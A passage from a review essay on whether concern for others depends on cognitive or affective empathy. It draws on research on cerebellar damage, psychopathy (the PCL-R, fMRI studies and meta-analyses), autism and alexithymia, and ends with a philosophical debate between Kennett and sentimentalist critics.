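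Different types of spinocerebellar ataxia have sometimes produced opposite patterns of impairment. Sokolovsky, Cook and colleagues (2010), in *A Preliminary Characterisation of Cognition and Social Cognition in Spinocerebellar Ataxia*, gave patients with types 1, 2 and 7 the same tests that patients with types 3 and 6 had taken earlier. According to the review by Ciricugno and colleagues, patients with types 3 and 6 had trouble with theory of mind but could attribute basic emotions to people in stories, while patients with types 2 and 7 showed the reverse. This apparent double dissociation is uncertain, because a later study described in the same review found that patients with type 2 did have trouble understanding false beliefs, and because the various types also damage different regions outside the cerebellum. *Cerebellar Stroke Impairs Executive Functions But Not Theory of Mind* (2013)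 adds to the disagreement.

Even a reliable double dissociation here would only separate two forms of cognitive empathy, and the telephone salesman needs both to make his sale.

### Untested concern

None of these studies tested whether cerebellar patients would help someone or measured how much they cared about another person's welfare. The syndrome's emotional symptoms are a poor substitute for such measures. A man who shows little emotion may still be worried about his sick wife, and one who jokes at her bedside may still care about her but be unable to control his joking. The link between the vermis and emotional change therefore suggests that people use different parts of the cerebellum to regulate their own emotions and to predict other people, but it provides little evidence about whether either part is needed for concern.

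The nearest evidence comes from questions about lack of empathy in an early version of the scale that Burt and Schmahmann used. Relatives of 57 patients and of 57 healthy people filled it in. They reported more lack of empathy in patients whose disease had spread beyond the cerebellum, though only just significantly (P = 0.05), and no clear difference in patients whose disease was confined to it (P = 0.49). A relative might call someone unempathetic because he is cold or because he misreads people, so these answers can't separate concern from understanding. A 2011 paper on damage to both sides of the cerebellum also covered empathy, but Beuriat and colleagues cite it only for theory of mind.

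Frontotemporal dementia also involves the cerebellum. Olivito, Quaranta and colleagues (2022), in *The Cerebellum Is a Key Structure in the Neural Network for Mentalizing*, found that 15 patients with the behavioural variant had lost tissue in Crus I and Crus II. Patients who scored lower on the eyes test tended to have unusually strong connections between parts of the cerebellum and the cerebral regions involved in inferring mental states. But these patients have much heavier damage in the frontal and temporal lobes, and the researchers did not relate the cerebellar changes to the patients' loss of concern.

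Asking cerebellar patients to rate their own concern would not settle whether they care about others. *Cerebellar damage impairs the self-rating of regret feeling in a gambling task* (Clausi, Coricelli and colleagues, 2015) reports that such patients have trouble rating their own regret. A better test would record what patients do for a stranger, as Lockwood and colleagues did with vmPFC patients, and compare patients with damage to the vermis with those whose damage is further to the side. It would need a different task from Lockwood's hand-squeezing, because patients with poor coordination might fail that task however much they wanted to help.

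## Psychopathy: what people can do and what they do unprompted

The telephone salesman is more like the popular picture of a psychopath than like any of the patients described so far. Psychopathy is a cluster of traits that includes callousness, shallow emotion and manipulation. It is not caused by any known injury, unlike the "pseudopsychopathy" that can follow vmPFC damage, so it can't show which brain regions people need to care about others. But many researchers regard it as the clearest example of understanding without concern.

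People with many callous traits report less concern for others and, on average, understand others slightly less well. Some experiments suggest that they can share another person's feelings when a researcher tells them to, but do so less than other people without that instruction. One recent review found little evidence that psychopathic offenders lack empathy of any kind.

### Blair's account

In 2005 the psychologist James Blair gave the best-known version of the standard account. He argued that psychopathic people understand what others think and feel well enough but respond weakly to their distress or, in this report's terms, that their cognitive empathy is intact but their affective empathy is reduced.

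Blair's theory, outlined in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023), also explains how this could lead to violence. Suppose a four-year-old pushes another child off a swing, and the other child cries. Most children find the crying unpleasant. After a few such episodes, they feel uneasy at the thought of pushing someone and hold back even when no adult is watching. A child who doesn't mind the crying never develops this unease. As an adult, he may know that his victim is frightened, but her fear doesn't stop him.

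In Blair's theory, an ordinary child only has to dislike another child's crying to learn not to hurt him. That dislike is closer to personal distress than to concern. He need not feel sad along with the other child or wish him well. So even if the theory is right, it doesn't explain why some people also want to help.

Many versions of the account give the amygdala a central role, because in most scanning studies it responded weakly to frightening or distressing pictures in psychopathic people. But the patient SM, who lost her amygdala on both sides, seems to be unusually kind. A weak amygdala response therefore can't be enough to make someone callous.

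The claim that psychopathic people's understanding of others is intact rests on tests in which they did no worse than other people. Chang, Tillem and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, found this consistently for tests about beliefs and intentions, but results for emotions were mixed, perhaps because some tests were harder. In one study, adults with psychopathy could tell from a cartoon that a character loved a certain object, but had trouble telling whether he loved the same object as another character. In another, callous adolescents were worse than others at judging the feelings of guests in a 15-minute film of a dinner party. The salesman's task is more like the film test than the cartoon test, because he has to follow the widow's mood throughout a long conversation.

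### The Psychopathy Checklist

Most studies of offenders use the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the psychologist Robert Hare developed. A trained assessor interviews the person, reads their institutional files and scores 20 items as 0 (no evidence), 1 (some evidence) or 2 (pervasive evidence). The items fall mainly into two groups, called factors, each with two parts.

| Factor | Part | Examples of what the assessor scores |
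|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | Interpersonal | Manipulation, pathological lying |
| Factor 1 | Affective | Callousness or lack of empathy, shallow emotion |
| Factor 2 | Lifestyle | Irresponsibility, impulsiveness |
| Factor 2 | Antisocial | Criminal behaviour, poor self-control |

The maximum score is 40, and in the United States a score of 30 or more usually counts as psychopathy, though some researchers use 25. About 15–25% of prisoners reach the cut-off, compared with around 1% of the general population. Antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis based on persistent rule-breaking and aggression, is much more common, and half to two-thirds of male prisoners meet its criteria.

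Because "callous/lack of empathy" is itself an item, a finding that people with high scores have less empathy is partly circular. But the item adds at most two points, so someone can reach 30 without it. Factor 1 has eight items, Factor 2 has ten, and two items belong to neither. Someone with full marks on everything outside Factor 1 has 24 points, and needs only six of Factor 1's 16 points to reach 30. Campos, Pasion and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, describe the concern that this scoring leads assessors to overdiagnose psychopathy in people such as repeat offenders with a long history of drug use.

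This affects real samples too. In *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, Radecki, Maurer and colleagues (2026) studied 178 men who scored 30 or more. Their scores on Factor 1, which measures interpersonal and emotional traits, ranged from 8 to the maximum of 16.

Outside prisons, researchers usually rely on questionnaires in which people rate their own psychopathic traits. *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* (Eisenbarth, Carrington and colleagues, 2025) reports that some studies have found less than 3% shared variance, a correlation below about 0.17, between self-rated Factor 1 traits and assessors' ratings of the same traits. A student who scores high on a questionnaire may therefore have little in common with a prisoner who scores high on the Checklist.

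### Imagining pain to oneself and to another

In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) tested whether psychopathic men respond to another person's pain when they deliberately imagine it. They scanned 121 male prisoners, of whom 37 had high Checklist scores (30 or more), 44 intermediate and 40 low (20 or less). The men saw photographs of hands and feet, each for 1.4 seconds. Some showed a door closing on a finger or a heavy object trapping a toe, and others showed similar scenes without an injury. Before each block of photographs, the researchers told the men to imagine the events happening either to themselves or to someone else.

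When the men imagined the injuries happening to themselves, those with high scores showed a stronger response in the anterior insula and midcingulate cortex than those with low scores. The right amygdala responded in all three groups. So the men with high scores could respond to the sight of an injury. When they imagined the same injuries happening to someone else, their insula responded more weakly than that of men with low scores. Across the whole sample, men with higher Factor 1 scores tended to have weaker responses in the insula (a correlation of −0.27) and the amygdala (−0.26). Factor 1 scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in each response.

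The paper's subtitle states that imagining another person in pain "does not evoke empathy" in psychopathy. That goes beyond the evidence, because the researchers report only brain responses, not how the men felt about the injured person. Decety and colleagues accept that this network also responds to striking events unrelated to pain. The men with high scores may therefore have found someone else's trapped finger less interesting, which isn't quite the same as failing to share the pain.

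Decety and colleagues also found that the ventral striatum, a region that becomes active when people expect a reward, responded more strongly in men with high psychopathy scores when they imagined another person's pain. They suggest that these men might enjoy it. But the striatum also helps direct behaviour towards goals, and nobody asked the men whether they felt pleasure, so this is weak evidence of sadism.

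The bodily part of sharing pain seems to be intact in psychopathy. Decety and colleagues cite an experiment in which students watched videos of a needle pricking a hand. Those with more psychopathic traits showed a stronger sensorimotor response than the others. Young offenders with psychopathic traits also showed more of this response when they saw people get hurt, but they lacked an early electrical sign of emotional arousal. If psychopathic people lack some part of shared pain, it is probably the unpleasantness rather than the bodily response.

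### Ability and propensity

The prisoners in Decety's study were told to imagine someone else's pain. In most earlier experiments, psychopathic people had only watched pictures while researchers recorded their reactions. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* (2018) points out that a weak reaction under these conditions shows what people do unprompted, but not what they can do.

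Meffert, Gazzola and colleagues (2013) tested this difference directly in *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy*, comparing 18 psychopathic offenders with a control group. The participants watched film clips, described in TherapyToronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy*, of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. The researchers first asked them to watch the clips as they would a favourite film. They then showed the clips again and asked participants to try to feel what one of the people was feeling. Finally, they touched the participants' own hands in similar ways to see which brain regions responded to the real experience.

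During the first viewing, those regions responded less in the psychopathic men than in the control group. When the men were trying to empathise, the difference between the groups was much smaller. If the psychopathic men had lacked the capacity to share what others felt, the instruction to empathise should have made little difference.

Christian Keysers and Valeria Gazzola, who both worked on the experiment, explain the result by distinguishing the ability to empathise when asked from the propensity to empathise unprompted. On this view, the salesman could feel some of the widow's fear if he tried, but he ordinarily doesn't try, and hearing her voice isn't enough to make him feel it. Someone without the ability would feel nothing even if he tried.

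*Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* describes similar results in another group of offenders. When the offenders simply looked at unpleasant pictures, emotion-related regions were less active in those with high Checklist scores than in the others. When the researchers told them to increase their emotional response, activity rose in every group, including in the left insula. That alone doesn't show that the groups became equal. People can also make themselves more upset by a picture without feeling anything for the person in it.

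Decety's results seem to conflict with the ability account, because the prisoners in his study responded weakly to another person's pain even when told to imagine it. But Decety's team asked participants to imagine an event happening to someone else, which a person can do without emotion, whereas Meffert's team asked participants to feel what the other person felt.

A simpler explanation may also reconcile the two studies. Men told to feel what an actor feels might imagine that the hand in the film is their own, and Decety's experiment shows that psychopathic men respond strongly when they imagine an injury to themselves. If Meffert's participants did this, the instruction revealed an ability to respond to their own imagined pain and use that response as a guide to someone else's. Most people may share feelings in much the same way, but this ability isn't concern for the other person. Neither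 study can show which strategy the men used, and 18 offenders is a small sample for a general account of psychopathy.

The ability account also doesn't explain why these men don't empathise unprompted. They may concentrate on their own goals and pay little attention to anything else, including other people's feelings. Another possibility is what Eisenbarth and colleagues call the Motivational Framework, in which psychopathic people can respond to emotional information but usually lack the motivation. If the problem is attention, pointing out a victim's distress might be enough to make the man empathise, but if it is motivation, he would also need a reason to care about it.

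The second explanation may reverse cause and effect in Blair's theory. A man might be callous because he rarely shares other people's distress, or he might rarely share it because he doesn't care about them, just as people seldom wonder how a stranger's driving test went. If so, a low propensity to empathise results from low concern and can't explain it.

### Taking another's perspective unprompted

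The same question applies to cognitive empathy. People often register what someone else can see without meaning to. In a common test, participants look at a picture of a cartoon figure facing one wall of a room that has dots on its walls. The participant might see three dots while the figure can see only two. When asked how many dots they themselves see, people tend to answer more slowly if the figure sees a different number, as though its view interfered with their own.

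Drayton and colleagues (2018) gave a test of this kind to male offenders. Those with psychopathy were less affected by the figure's view when it was irrelevant, but they could report what the figure saw when the task required it. *Rational, emotional, or both* takes this result as evidence that psychopathic people have trouble empathising automatically but can take someone's perspective deliberately. If so, the distinction between ability and propensity applies to understanding people as well as to sharing their feelings.

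However, counting the dots a cartoon figure can see is very different from understanding a frightened person. The test may not even involve thinking about minds, since a figure facing left could draw people's attention to the left just as an arrow would. If so, the psychopathic men might have been less affected because they concentrated better on their own task. That would fit the explanation based on attention, but it would not mean that the men failed to understand anyone.

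Chang and colleagues, who include one of Drayton's co-authors, conclude from a wider range of studies that psychopathic people can work out what others think and feel when a task requires it but don't do so automatically. They add that these people may not notice the problem in themselves. Young people with callous traits report little or no difficulty understanding others, but their parents and teachers report more. The adults may be describing what the young people usually do, while the young people are judging what they can do. But the young people may also be overrating themselves, or the adults may be assuming that an unkind child doesn't understand.

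### Three reviews of the evidence

Three recent reviews reached different conclusions. Song and colleagues covered only tests of theory of mind, and Campos and colleagues covered both cognitive and affective empathy. *Do psychopathic persons lack empathy* (Larsen, McLaren and colleagues, 2025) included only studies that used versions of the Psychopathy Checklist.

| | Song and colleagues | Campos and colleagues | Larsen and colleagues |
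|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 42 studies, 7,463 people | 477 records, 142,692 people | 66 studies, 5,711 people |
| Measure of psychopathy | Checklist or questionnaires | Several, based on different models | Checklist only |
| Method | Averaged the effects | Averaged the effects | Counted the significant results |
| Main result | Slightly worse theory of mind (*r* = −0.126) | Less affective (*g* = −0.40) and cognitive (*g* = −0.22) empathy | 89% of 1,672 results not significant |

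Song and colleagues found that people with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse on tests of theory of mind. The correlation was −0.126, which means that psychopathic traits account for only about 1.6% of the differences in people's scores. Reviews of schizophrenia, by comparison, have found correlations of about 0.5 between the illness and poor theory of mind. The correlation with psychopathic traits was similar on average for tests about beliefs (−0.146) and tests about emotions (−0.118), which counts against the idea that psychopathic people understand thoughts normally and have trouble only with feelings. Interpersonal and affective traits had a slightly stronger correlation with scores (−0.130) than lifestyle and antisocial traits did (−0.112), and the difference was statistically significant.

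This result helps explain why earlier researchers believed that understanding was intact. Song and colleagues estimate that the typical study had only about a 22% chance of detecting an effect of this size, and that an 80% chance would require about 388 participants. Blair's own 1996 study of theory of mind compared 25 psychopathic offenders with 25 others. Studies that small would usually miss an effect of this size.

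The result is least certain for the people the theory mainly concerns. In samples from prisons, forensic settings and psychiatric institutions, the average correlation was −0.107, with a confidence interval from −0.237 to 0.023. These people might have no deficit, or one almost twice as large as the overall average.

Song and colleagues suggest that psychopathic people may try to manipulate others without truly understanding them, and add that, anecdotally, such people's flattery can seem exaggerated or insincere. Another possible explanation is that psychopathic people put less effort into the tests. A test with right and wrong answers measures ability only if people try, and someone with little interest in other people may not think hard about what a character in a story feels.

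Campos and colleagues found that high-psychopathy groups had a larger deficit in affective empathy than in cognitive empathy. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in these groups had less affective empathy than about 66% of the comparison group and less cognitive empathy than about 59%. Groups defined by antisocial behaviour instead had a larger deficit in cognitive empathy (−0.43) than in affective empathy (−0.11).

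These averages cross over, as a double dissociation requires. But the two kinds of group come from different studies with different comparison groups, and many psychopathic people are also antisocial. Both kinds of group also had some deficit in both kinds of empathy. The pattern better supports the claim that callousness and rule-breaking are linked to empathy in different ways than the claim that either leaves one kind of empathy unimpaired.

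The label "affective empathy" is a problem here as well. Radecki and colleagues point out that reviews in this field, including the one by Campos and colleagues, have used the IRI's concern scale to measure affective empathy. The larger deficit may therefore be partly a deficit in concern, which would make it more relevant to the salesman. Callous traits had the strongest link to low affective empathy, with correlations from −0.34 to −0.46, but this finding may be circular, because questionnaires about callousness and concern contain rather similar questions, which a person will probably answer the same way.

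Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for gain, fits the salesman particularly well. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025), a smaller review, found that people who scored higher on this trait had less affective empathy (−0.291) and slightly less cognitive empathy (−0.089). The average manipulator seems no better than other people at understanding his victims, though some individuals may well be.

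### Why counting and averaging disagree

Larsen and colleagues were the most sceptical, concluding that there is little evidence that people with high Checklist scores differ from others in empathy. Only 182 of the 1,672 results in the 66 studies they reviewed were statistically significant. Their review covered questionnaires and tests of emotion recognition, so it doesn't directly contradict the scanning experiments.

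They had a good reason not to average the results. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster* quotes their explanation that more than a third of the studies lacked some of the statistics needed, and that researchers had left more than a fifth of their test results unreported. If researchers tend to leave out results that show no difference, averaging the rest will exaggerate the deficit. This could have affected the reviews by Song and Campos, although Song's team found little sign of publication bias.

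Counting significant results has a different weakness, because small studies often miss real effects. Larsen's 66 studies averaged about 87 participants. A study that size has only about a one in five chance of detecting a correlation as small as Song's, so around 80% of the results would not be significant even if every effect were real and that small.

In fact, 89% of the results were not significant. If there were no effects, about 5% of the results, or 84, would be significant by chance, but Larsen's team counted 182. That is more than chance alone should produce, but fewer than one would expect if every measure had shown an effect like Song's. Small real effects on some measures and none on many others would produce this pattern, and so would selective reporting. These calculations are rough because each study contributed about 25 results on average, and results from the same people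 are not independent.

One of Larsen's findings does suggest selective reporting. Studies with more statistical power should detect real effects more often, but in this review they had fewer significant results (about 11%) than studies with less power (about 19%). This pattern would be expected if small studies were published mainly when they found a significant result.

The reviews also drew on studies of different groups of people. Checklist studies often compare prisoners with other prisoners, and Decety's low scorers were all convicted men. If prisoners in general have less empathy than the public, as the results for antisocial groups suggest, comparing them with each other will hide part of the deficit. Questionnaire studies of students and other volunteers avoid this problem but measure psychopathy less directly. Eisenbarth and colleagues found only eight studies that had used both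 kinds of measure in the same people. Performance on emotional tasks had no clear link to psychopathy on either measure, but with so few studies, this is weak evidence that the choice of measure makes no difference.

Assessors have already judged whether each person lacks empathy, so Larsen and colleagues also argue that when people with high psychopathy scores do as well as others on empathy tests, the assessors' impressions were probably wrong. The distinction between ability and propensity offers another explanation. Both the assessment and the test could be accurate, because an assessor reads about how a man has treated people over many years, whereas a test records what he can do in an hour when asked. This doesn't explain the many null results from questionnaires, though, since these often ask about a person's habits.

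No detailed rebuttal of Larsen's review seems to have appeared. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* cites the review as a sign that the usual account is too simple, but still describes low affective empathy as typical of psychopathy.

### Lower concern in 804 prisoners

Radecki and colleagues come closer to an answer, although they did not present their study as one. They gave the IRI's concern and perspective-taking scales to 804 male prisoners, far more people than the average study in Larsen's review included. They compared the 178 men who scored high on the Checklist with 289 who scored 20 or less.

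The men with high scores rated themselves lower on both scales, and the difference was larger for concern. That difference remained after the researchers adjusted for perspective-taking, so psychopathic men reported less concern than other prisoners who said they took other people's perspectives just as often. The difference in perspective-taking was no longer significant after adjusting for concern. Across the whole sample, Factor 1 was independently linked to low concern, and Factor 2 to low perspective-taking.

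The perspective-taking scale measures how much people tend to consider others' perspectives, not how accurately they do it. Men who care less about others may have less reason to wonder what others think, which would explain the results. But the researchers measured everything at one time, so the results don't show whether this is what happens. The men may also have misjudged themselves or tried to make a good impression, as Radecki and colleagues acknowledge.

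Brain structure does little to explain the lower concern. Radecki and colleagues found no link between the thickness or surface area of the cortex and the men's scores on either scale. Earlier studies had mostly found less grey matter in psychopathic people, but these men had a larger cortical surface. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on psychopathy and the region that includes the vmPFC, and found "predominantly null relationships". Psychopathic people may sometimes behave like patients with vmPFC damage, but there is little reason to think they have a natural version of the same injury.

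Lower self-reported concern is therefore the best-supported part of the standard account. The evidence for weaker spontaneous sharing of feelings is suggestive but comes from a few scanning experiments. Understanding seems to be slightly impaired on average, not fully intact as the standard account claims, though the deficit is small enough that many psychopathic people must understand others perfectly well. None of these differences is large enough to reveal much about an individual. A Checklist score of 32, for example, is poor evidence about whether a man could understand his victim, or feel for her if he tried. Larsen and colleagues warn that courts may sentence people more harshly because they assume that anyone with a high score has no empathy.

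## Concern without easy mind-reading or shared feeling: autism, alexithymia and compassion

Psychopathic people seem to understand others fairly well but care about them less. Autism, a developmental condition that makes social communication harder and usually involves repetitive behaviour or intense, narrow interests, may involve the reverse. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* repeats a common proposal that autistic people have trouble with cognitive empathy but not affective empathy, the opposite of the standard account of psychopathy.

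There is fairly good evidence that people can care about others they find hard to read, as long as they notice or are told that the other person is suffering. People can also feel concern without sharing the other person's distress. Some philosophers argue that autistic people's concern rests on reasons instead of feelings, but nobody has found people who care about others without feeling anything for them.

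### Two groups of boys

*Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) compared these two profiles in a study of 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Twenty-one had a diagnosis of autism, and 21 had psychopathic tendencies, meaning that their teachers gave them high ratings for both bad behaviour and callousness. Another 23 behaved badly but were not especially callous, and 31 had neither problem.

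Two tests measured cognitive empathy. The first was a false-belief story about hidden chocolate. In the second, the boys watched cartoons of two triangles that seemed to trick or influence each other, then described what had happened. The researchers scored how much each description referred to deliberate actions and mental states, and how well it matched what the cartoon's makers had intended.

To measure concern, the researchers asked the boys to imagine hurting another boy, either in retaliation or to get something they wanted. The boys then rated how much they would care about possible results, such as being punished or making the victim feel bad. They also rated how strongly they would feel fear, guilt and other emotions in everyday situations.

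| Average score | Psychopathic tendencies | Bad behaviour only | Autism | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief story (out of 14) | 14.00 | 13.65 | 13.20 | 13.93 |
| Triangles: mental states described (out of 20) | 12.26 | 13.16 | 11.19 | 13.75 |
| Triangles: match with intended meaning (out of 8) | 3.95 | 4.26 | 3.93 | 4.42 |
| Own fear (1 to 4) | 2.28 | 2.54 | 3.09 | 2.90 |
| Own guilt (1 to 4) | 2.89 | 3.27 | 3.43 | 3.35 |

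The autistic boys did worse than the comparison boys on the belief story (P = 0.05) and attributed fewer mental states to the triangles (P = 0.01). But they did not differ significantly from the comparison boys in how much they said they would care about a victim. The boys with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less than the comparison boys about making a victim feel bad by hurting him to get something (P = 0.02). They also said they would feel less bad about their own behaviour than the autistic boys did (P = 0.02).

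The difference was reversed on the belief story, where the boys with psychopathic tendencies scored higher than the autistic boys (P = 0.03). A double dissociation requires this crossover, but the evidence that the callous boys had normal understanding is weak. The belief story was so easy that all the callous boys got full marks, and the autistic boys lost less than one point on average. On the harder triangles test, the callous boys scored about 0.6 standard deviations below the comparison boys in describing mental states. That difference was not significant, but a study of this size could easily miss a real difference that large. The callous boys' descriptions also matched the intended meaning no better than the autistic boys' did.

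The evidence that the autistic boys cared is somewhat better. Each question stated what the other person felt, so the answers showed how much a boy thought he would care once he knew about someone's distress. However, the boys were only predicting their own reactions, and some may have given the answer they thought an adult wanted. Their teachers rated the autistic boys as more callous than the comparison boys (26.8 against 20.0, where 32 or more counted as high). Some of the autistic boys may have cared less than they said, or the teachers may have mistaken awkwardness for indifference.

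In an experiment by Sigman and colleagues, described in Bollard's *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency* (2013), parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely than other children to notice, but those who did were as likely to become upset and to comfort the parent. The autistic children who noticed may have been the more socially responsive ones, so the result does not show that the rest would have reacted the same way if they had noticed.

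In another experiment that Bollard describes, Dziobek and colleagues showed autistic adults photographs of people and asked what those people felt. The autistic adults gave fewer correct answers than other adults, but when the researchers told them the correct answers, they reacted emotionally about as strongly as the others. Bollard concludes that autistic people's difficulty is mainly one of knowledge, and quotes the autistic writer Jim Sinclair, who called it "not understanding rather than not caring".

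These results fit those from Alzheimer's disease, in which patients took other people's perspectives less but still felt concern for them. They don't show that concern needs no understanding, because a child who thinks his father is only playing with the hammer has no reason to comfort him.

### Difficulty reading one's own feelings

Studies of affective empathy in autism disagree more than studies of perspective-taking. *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* reports that some studies found it reduced and others found it normal or heightened. One likely reason is that, here too, some researchers measure concern, others personal distress, and others a combination of the two.

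Another possible reason is that many autistic people have *alexithymia*, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings. For example, a woman with alexithymia may notice that her stomach is tight and she can't sleep, but not realise she is dreading her father's operation. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Kinnaird, Stewart and Tchanturia found alexithymia in about half of autistic people and about 5% of others.

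Valdespino, Antezana and colleagues (2017), in *Alexithymia as a Transdiagnostic Precursor to Empathy Abnormalities*, explain how alexithymia could reduce shared feeling. On one theory, a person who sees a friend in trouble imagines being in the friend's position, feels something similar as a result, and uses that feeling to understand the friend. Someone who can't tell what she is feeling would have trouble with the last step. In one study they describe, people with more alexithymia gave lower estimates of others' pain when judging from facial expressions.

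Geoffrey Bird and colleagues tested whether alexithymia, rather than autism, explains reduced affective empathy. They scanned autistic and non-autistic people while someone close to them received a painful stimulus. People with more alexithymia had a weaker response in the left anterior insula. Once the researchers adjusted for alexithymia, the autistic and non-autistic groups no longer differed. An autistic person without alexithymia may therefore share other people's pain as much as anyone else, and a non-autistic person with alexithymia may share it less.

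This is good evidence against treating autism itself as a lack of shared feeling, but it depends on using insula activity to measure that feeling. Damage to the insula is associated with more severe alexithymia, so a weaker insula response might mean that people with alexithymia are less aware of all their feelings, including those they share with others. The scans also didn't measure concern, and a man who can't say whether he is sad may still drive across town to sit with a grieving friend.

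### Misreading autistic people

Non-autistic people also misread autistic people. Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues filmed autistic and non-autistic people reacting to one of four events, then asked non-autistic viewers to guess from the films which event had happened. The viewers guessed less accurately when the person was autistic. In a follow-up, other viewers rated the autistic people's reactions as expressive as the non-autistic people's for three of the four events, so a lack of expression doesn't seem to explain most of the difficulty. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, calls this mutual failure the "double empathy problem".

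Milton's point suggests that autistic people's low scores on tests of understanding may partly reflect how hard it is to understand someone whose reactions differ from one's own. The researchers who design the tests are mostly not autistic, and the tests mostly ask autistic people to interpret non-autistic people, or cartoons made by them. But autistic people's difficulties with false-belief stories are harder to explain this way, because those stories depend mainly on who has seen what.

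Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) applies the criticism to ethics. It responds to the philosopher Deborah Barnbaum and others, who argue that autistic people are not full moral agents because they have too little empathy. If failing to empathise disqualified someone as a moral agent, non-autistic people who fail to empathise with autistic people would be disqualified too.

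### Kennett's argument from reasons

The philosopher Jeanette Kennett used autism to argue for a very different conclusion in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002). She sides with Immanuel Kant, who held that morality rests on reason, against David Hume, who held that it rests on feeling. Her argument covers only autistic people without intellectual disability.

1. Psychopathic people lack moral concern, and the usual explanation is that they lack empathy.
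2. Autistic people also lack empathy.
3. Many autistic people nonetheless have strong moral concern.
4. So a lack of empathy can't explain why psychopathic people lack moral concern, and moral concern doesn't require empathy.
5. Autistic people differ from psychopathic people in having "reverence for reason", which leads them to look for the right thing to do and to do it because it is right.
6. So reverence for reason is enough for moral concern.

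Kennett, quoted in Driver's *Caring and Empathy* (2010), writes that autistic people can see that others' interests are "reason-giving in the same way as one's own". She argues that they may have great difficulty discovering what those interests are, but take them seriously once they know. On this view, empathy is still useful for finding out what other people need.

Kennett gives the example of Sinclair, who once met someone sobbing with grief. Sinclair could tell that the person was upset and that something would help, but didn't know what, and eventually worked out that the person needed to be touched. Kennett sees this as showing a concern to do the right thing, whatever that might turn out to be.

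The second premise is the weakest. Kennett treats empathy as imagining oneself in another person's position and thereby coming to share their feeling, so she assumes that someone who is bad at imagining this will also lack the shared feeling. Bollard points out that the experiments with the toy hammer and the photographs suggest otherwise. Sinclair recognised the other person's distress and, in Bollard's view, was moved by it. If autistic people still have feelings for others, their moral concern might be based on those feelings.

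However, Bollard's reply does not show that shared feeling is necessary, because she counts compassion as a kind of affective empathy. The autistic people in these studies may have felt sorry for someone without feeling what that person felt. If so, Kennett could still be right that concern does not require matching feelings, but her view that concern rests on reason alone would have less support.

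Bollard also questions the fifth premise, because Sinclair's action fits at least three motives. Sinclair might have wanted to do what was right, to do what people normally do when someone cries, or to comfort this particular person. Only the first is reverence for reason, and the story doesn't show which motive Sinclair had. The second would not be concern for the other person. The philosopher Michael Slote suspects that many of Kennett's examples are of this second kind, and that the people in them mainly wanted to fit in or to please others.

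### What else could motivate moral concern

Philosophers who side with Hume are called sentimentalists. One of the best known in this debate, Victoria McGeer, agrees with Kennett that moral concern doesn't depend on empathy alone, but thinks it still depends on emotion. According to Scholten van Aschat's *Modern sentimentalism is generally ‘Kantian rationalism in sentimentalist clothes’*, McGeer's *Varieties of moral agency* (2008) identifies three kinds of concern that go beyond self-interest: compassion for others, concern about the social order and one's place in it, and concern about a larger, "cosmic" order. In her view, reason helps people compare their aims and choose how to pursue them, but emotion determines which aims matter to them.

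McGeer's account can explain why some autistic people are strict about rules even when nobody is suffering. They may care strongly about order and be upset when a broken rule disturbs it. But someone who returns a lost wallet only because things should be in their proper place is not doing it for the owner's sake. If a love of order explains much of autistic people's moral behaviour, that behaviour is weaker evidence that they care about other people.

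Another sentimentalist, John Deigh, argues that reason can't create concern for others because moral reasoning already depends on it. Kant's test is whether everyone could follow the rule one is acting on. The telephone salesman could apply this test to his fraud and see that the widow has an interest in keeping her savings. But if he gives her interest no weight, seeing this will not stop him. Kennett would reply that the salesman doesn't fully understand what it is for something to be a reason. Deigh thinks the salesman lacks the kind of empathy that would make her interests count for him as his own do.

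According to Scholten van Aschat, Kennett later also defended her view by arguing that autistic people are very uncomfortable when their behaviour conflicts with their principles, while psychopathic people are not. Kennett takes this discomfort as a sign that autistic people respond to reasons. But McGeer can explain the same discomfort as a wish for order, so it does not support Kennett's view over McGeer's.

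Coelho, Bonatti and colleagues (2022), in *Moral Agency, Rules, and Temporality*, looked for more systematic evidence in ten memoirs by autistic people. All ten writers described feeling compassion and acting morally because of what they felt for someone. Nine described using rules to get by, and all ten applied their rules only to themselves. Donna Williams, for example, agreed never again to write graffiti on Parliament House. Ten minutes later she was caught writing different graffiti on a school wall, because she thought the rule covered only the first building.

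Coelho and colleagues conclude that feeling, not obedience to universal rules, explains these writers' moral actions. But they chose most of the memoirs from a list of 23 because the books discussed subjects like empathy, emotions and rules, so it is less surprising that all ten writers described compassion. Eight of the ten were women, and most were highly educated. Someone can also treat another person's pain as a reason to help without being good at applying general rules, so Williams's mistake isn't strong evidence against Kennett.

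The disagreement is partly about whether the feeling or the recognition of a reason comes first. Sentimentalists think people are moved by others' suffering and therefore treat it as a reason to act. Kennett (2008), in *Reasons, Reverence, and Value*, accepts that moral people often feel for others, but thinks these feelings can result from recognising reasons. To decide between the two views, researchers would need people who consistently give weight to others' interests but feel nothing for them. Autistic people are poor candidates because so many report compassion.

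Driver also defends sentimentalism, but makes a weaker claim than most of its supporters. She thinks moral agents have to care about doing the right thing, and that this caring rests on a desire that reason alone can't produce. In her view, they don't have to catch other people's emotions. This makes her position fairly close to Kennett's, and neither clearly requires warmth or sorrow. That would matter for an AI system that had goals but no feelings.

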